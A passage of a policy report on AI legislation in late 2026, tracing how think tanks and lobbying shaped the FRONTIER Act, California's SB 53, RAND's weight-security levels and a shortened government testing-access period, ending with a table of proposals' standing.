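Legislators have also fought over whether federal law should override state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. When an earlier draft appeared in June, Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. A Senate draft that negotiators discussed in September would have overridden state laws and created a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

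None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then have more power in Congress, but President Trump can veto bills, and he still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

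### From a California report to state law

The dates and wording of proposals and laws are better evidence of a think tank's influence than the credit it claims or the blame it gets from critics.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, the group recommended greater transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and his office said the law built on the group's report.

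The legislature adopted the first three recommendations but only a weak form of the fourth. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so developers only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. In *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out the law, Cuéllar and others return to how developers' claims can be checked.

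Parts of California's law then reappeared in federal proposals. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same figures. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right think tank AEI, reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Data breach laws spread similarly. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018, but Congress never passed a general federal version.

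### How lobbying for audits changed a bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal research group, that draft already included audits by IVOs, which CAISI would have overseen. In July the sponsors gave the oversight role to a new under secretary of commerce.

According to a press release, the sponsors revised the draft during seven weeks of feedback and narrowed the part that would override state laws. AVERI's policy director, Nat Purser, had objected to the first draft but praised the new one for its narrower override and "strong auditing provisions", and credited "substantial engagement and feedback" (Capitol Releases).

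This is fairly good evidence that outside groups changed the text, because the draft changed between two known dates and both sides gave the same explanation. It doesn't show which group caused which change. Both sides had a reason to exaggerate, since the sponsors wanted allies and AVERI wanted to look effective. So far the groups have influenced only a bill.

Similar wording is weaker evidence. Dean W. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, wrote a draft law that would leave states in charge of "uses and deployments and laws of general applicability" (Ball). The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable laws" and state rules on AI use and deployment. But lawyers commonly divide state and federal powers this way, and no public document shows that the sponsors took the wording from Ball.

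### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND has had more direct influence on official texts, though not all of it lasted. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of protection against theft. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop the kind of attacker specified for that level.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
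| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same states' hackers in their highest-priority operations |

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial equipment, already based its security levels on the attacker's skill and resources. Such levels are hard to verify in both fields, because an auditor can check whether a company has a particular lock or firewall but can't easily prove that it would stop a foreign intelligence service.

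The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from March 2025, adopted RAND's SL3 as the minimum goal for protecting unreleased weights. The final version, four months later, dropped the reference to RAND but kept its idea of starting from the attacker. Under that version, developers define their own security goal and specify which attackers it covers, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its own safety framework.

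American legislation is less specific. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the FRONTIER Act would require something similar, but neither sets a required level of security. Their only similarity to RAND's advice is the view that stolen weights are a serious danger, which many others share.

RAND probably had more influence on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The funding doesn't show that RAND's advice was wrong, and RAND also does a great deal of work for the US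 government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The 90 days that became 30

Industry can also get a proposal dropped before it becomes official, as it did with the 90-day access period planned for Executive Order 14409. The 30-day period that replaced it is long enough for benchmarks and some red teaming. It is probably too short for a large uplift study, though testers can measure hacking ability in other ways. The companies' concern was reasonable, because three months is a long time to hold back a product in a fast-moving market.

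The table gives each proposal's standing in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Model | Main obstacle | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can block a model | FDA review of medical devices' security | No agreed pass mark, and fear of political misuse | In the MONITOR Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, neither of which has passed |
| Licensed private auditors | Accredited laboratories for encryption products | Developers choose and pay the auditors | In the FRONTIER Act. Six companies have promised to hire auditors voluntarily. |
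| Stronger government testing centre | Britain's centre for testing Huawei equipment | Too few qualified staff | CAISSI tests models but can't block them. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. |
| Protection from lawsuits | The SAFETY Act and Ohio's cybersecurity law | Victims may lose compensation | Texas has a limited defence. California's SB 813 did not pass in 2025. |
| Voluntary tests | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Companies can refuse or delay | Current federal policy, with deadlines in December and January |
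| Public safety frameworks and incident reports | State laws on data breaches | Developers write their own frameworks | Law in California. New York's takes effect in January 2027. |
| RAND's security levels | IEC 62443 | Hard to verify against the strongest attackers | Named in a draft of the EU's Code but not in the final version |
| 90 days of government access | Early warning of software flaws | Companies objected to the delay | Cut to a maximum of 30 days |
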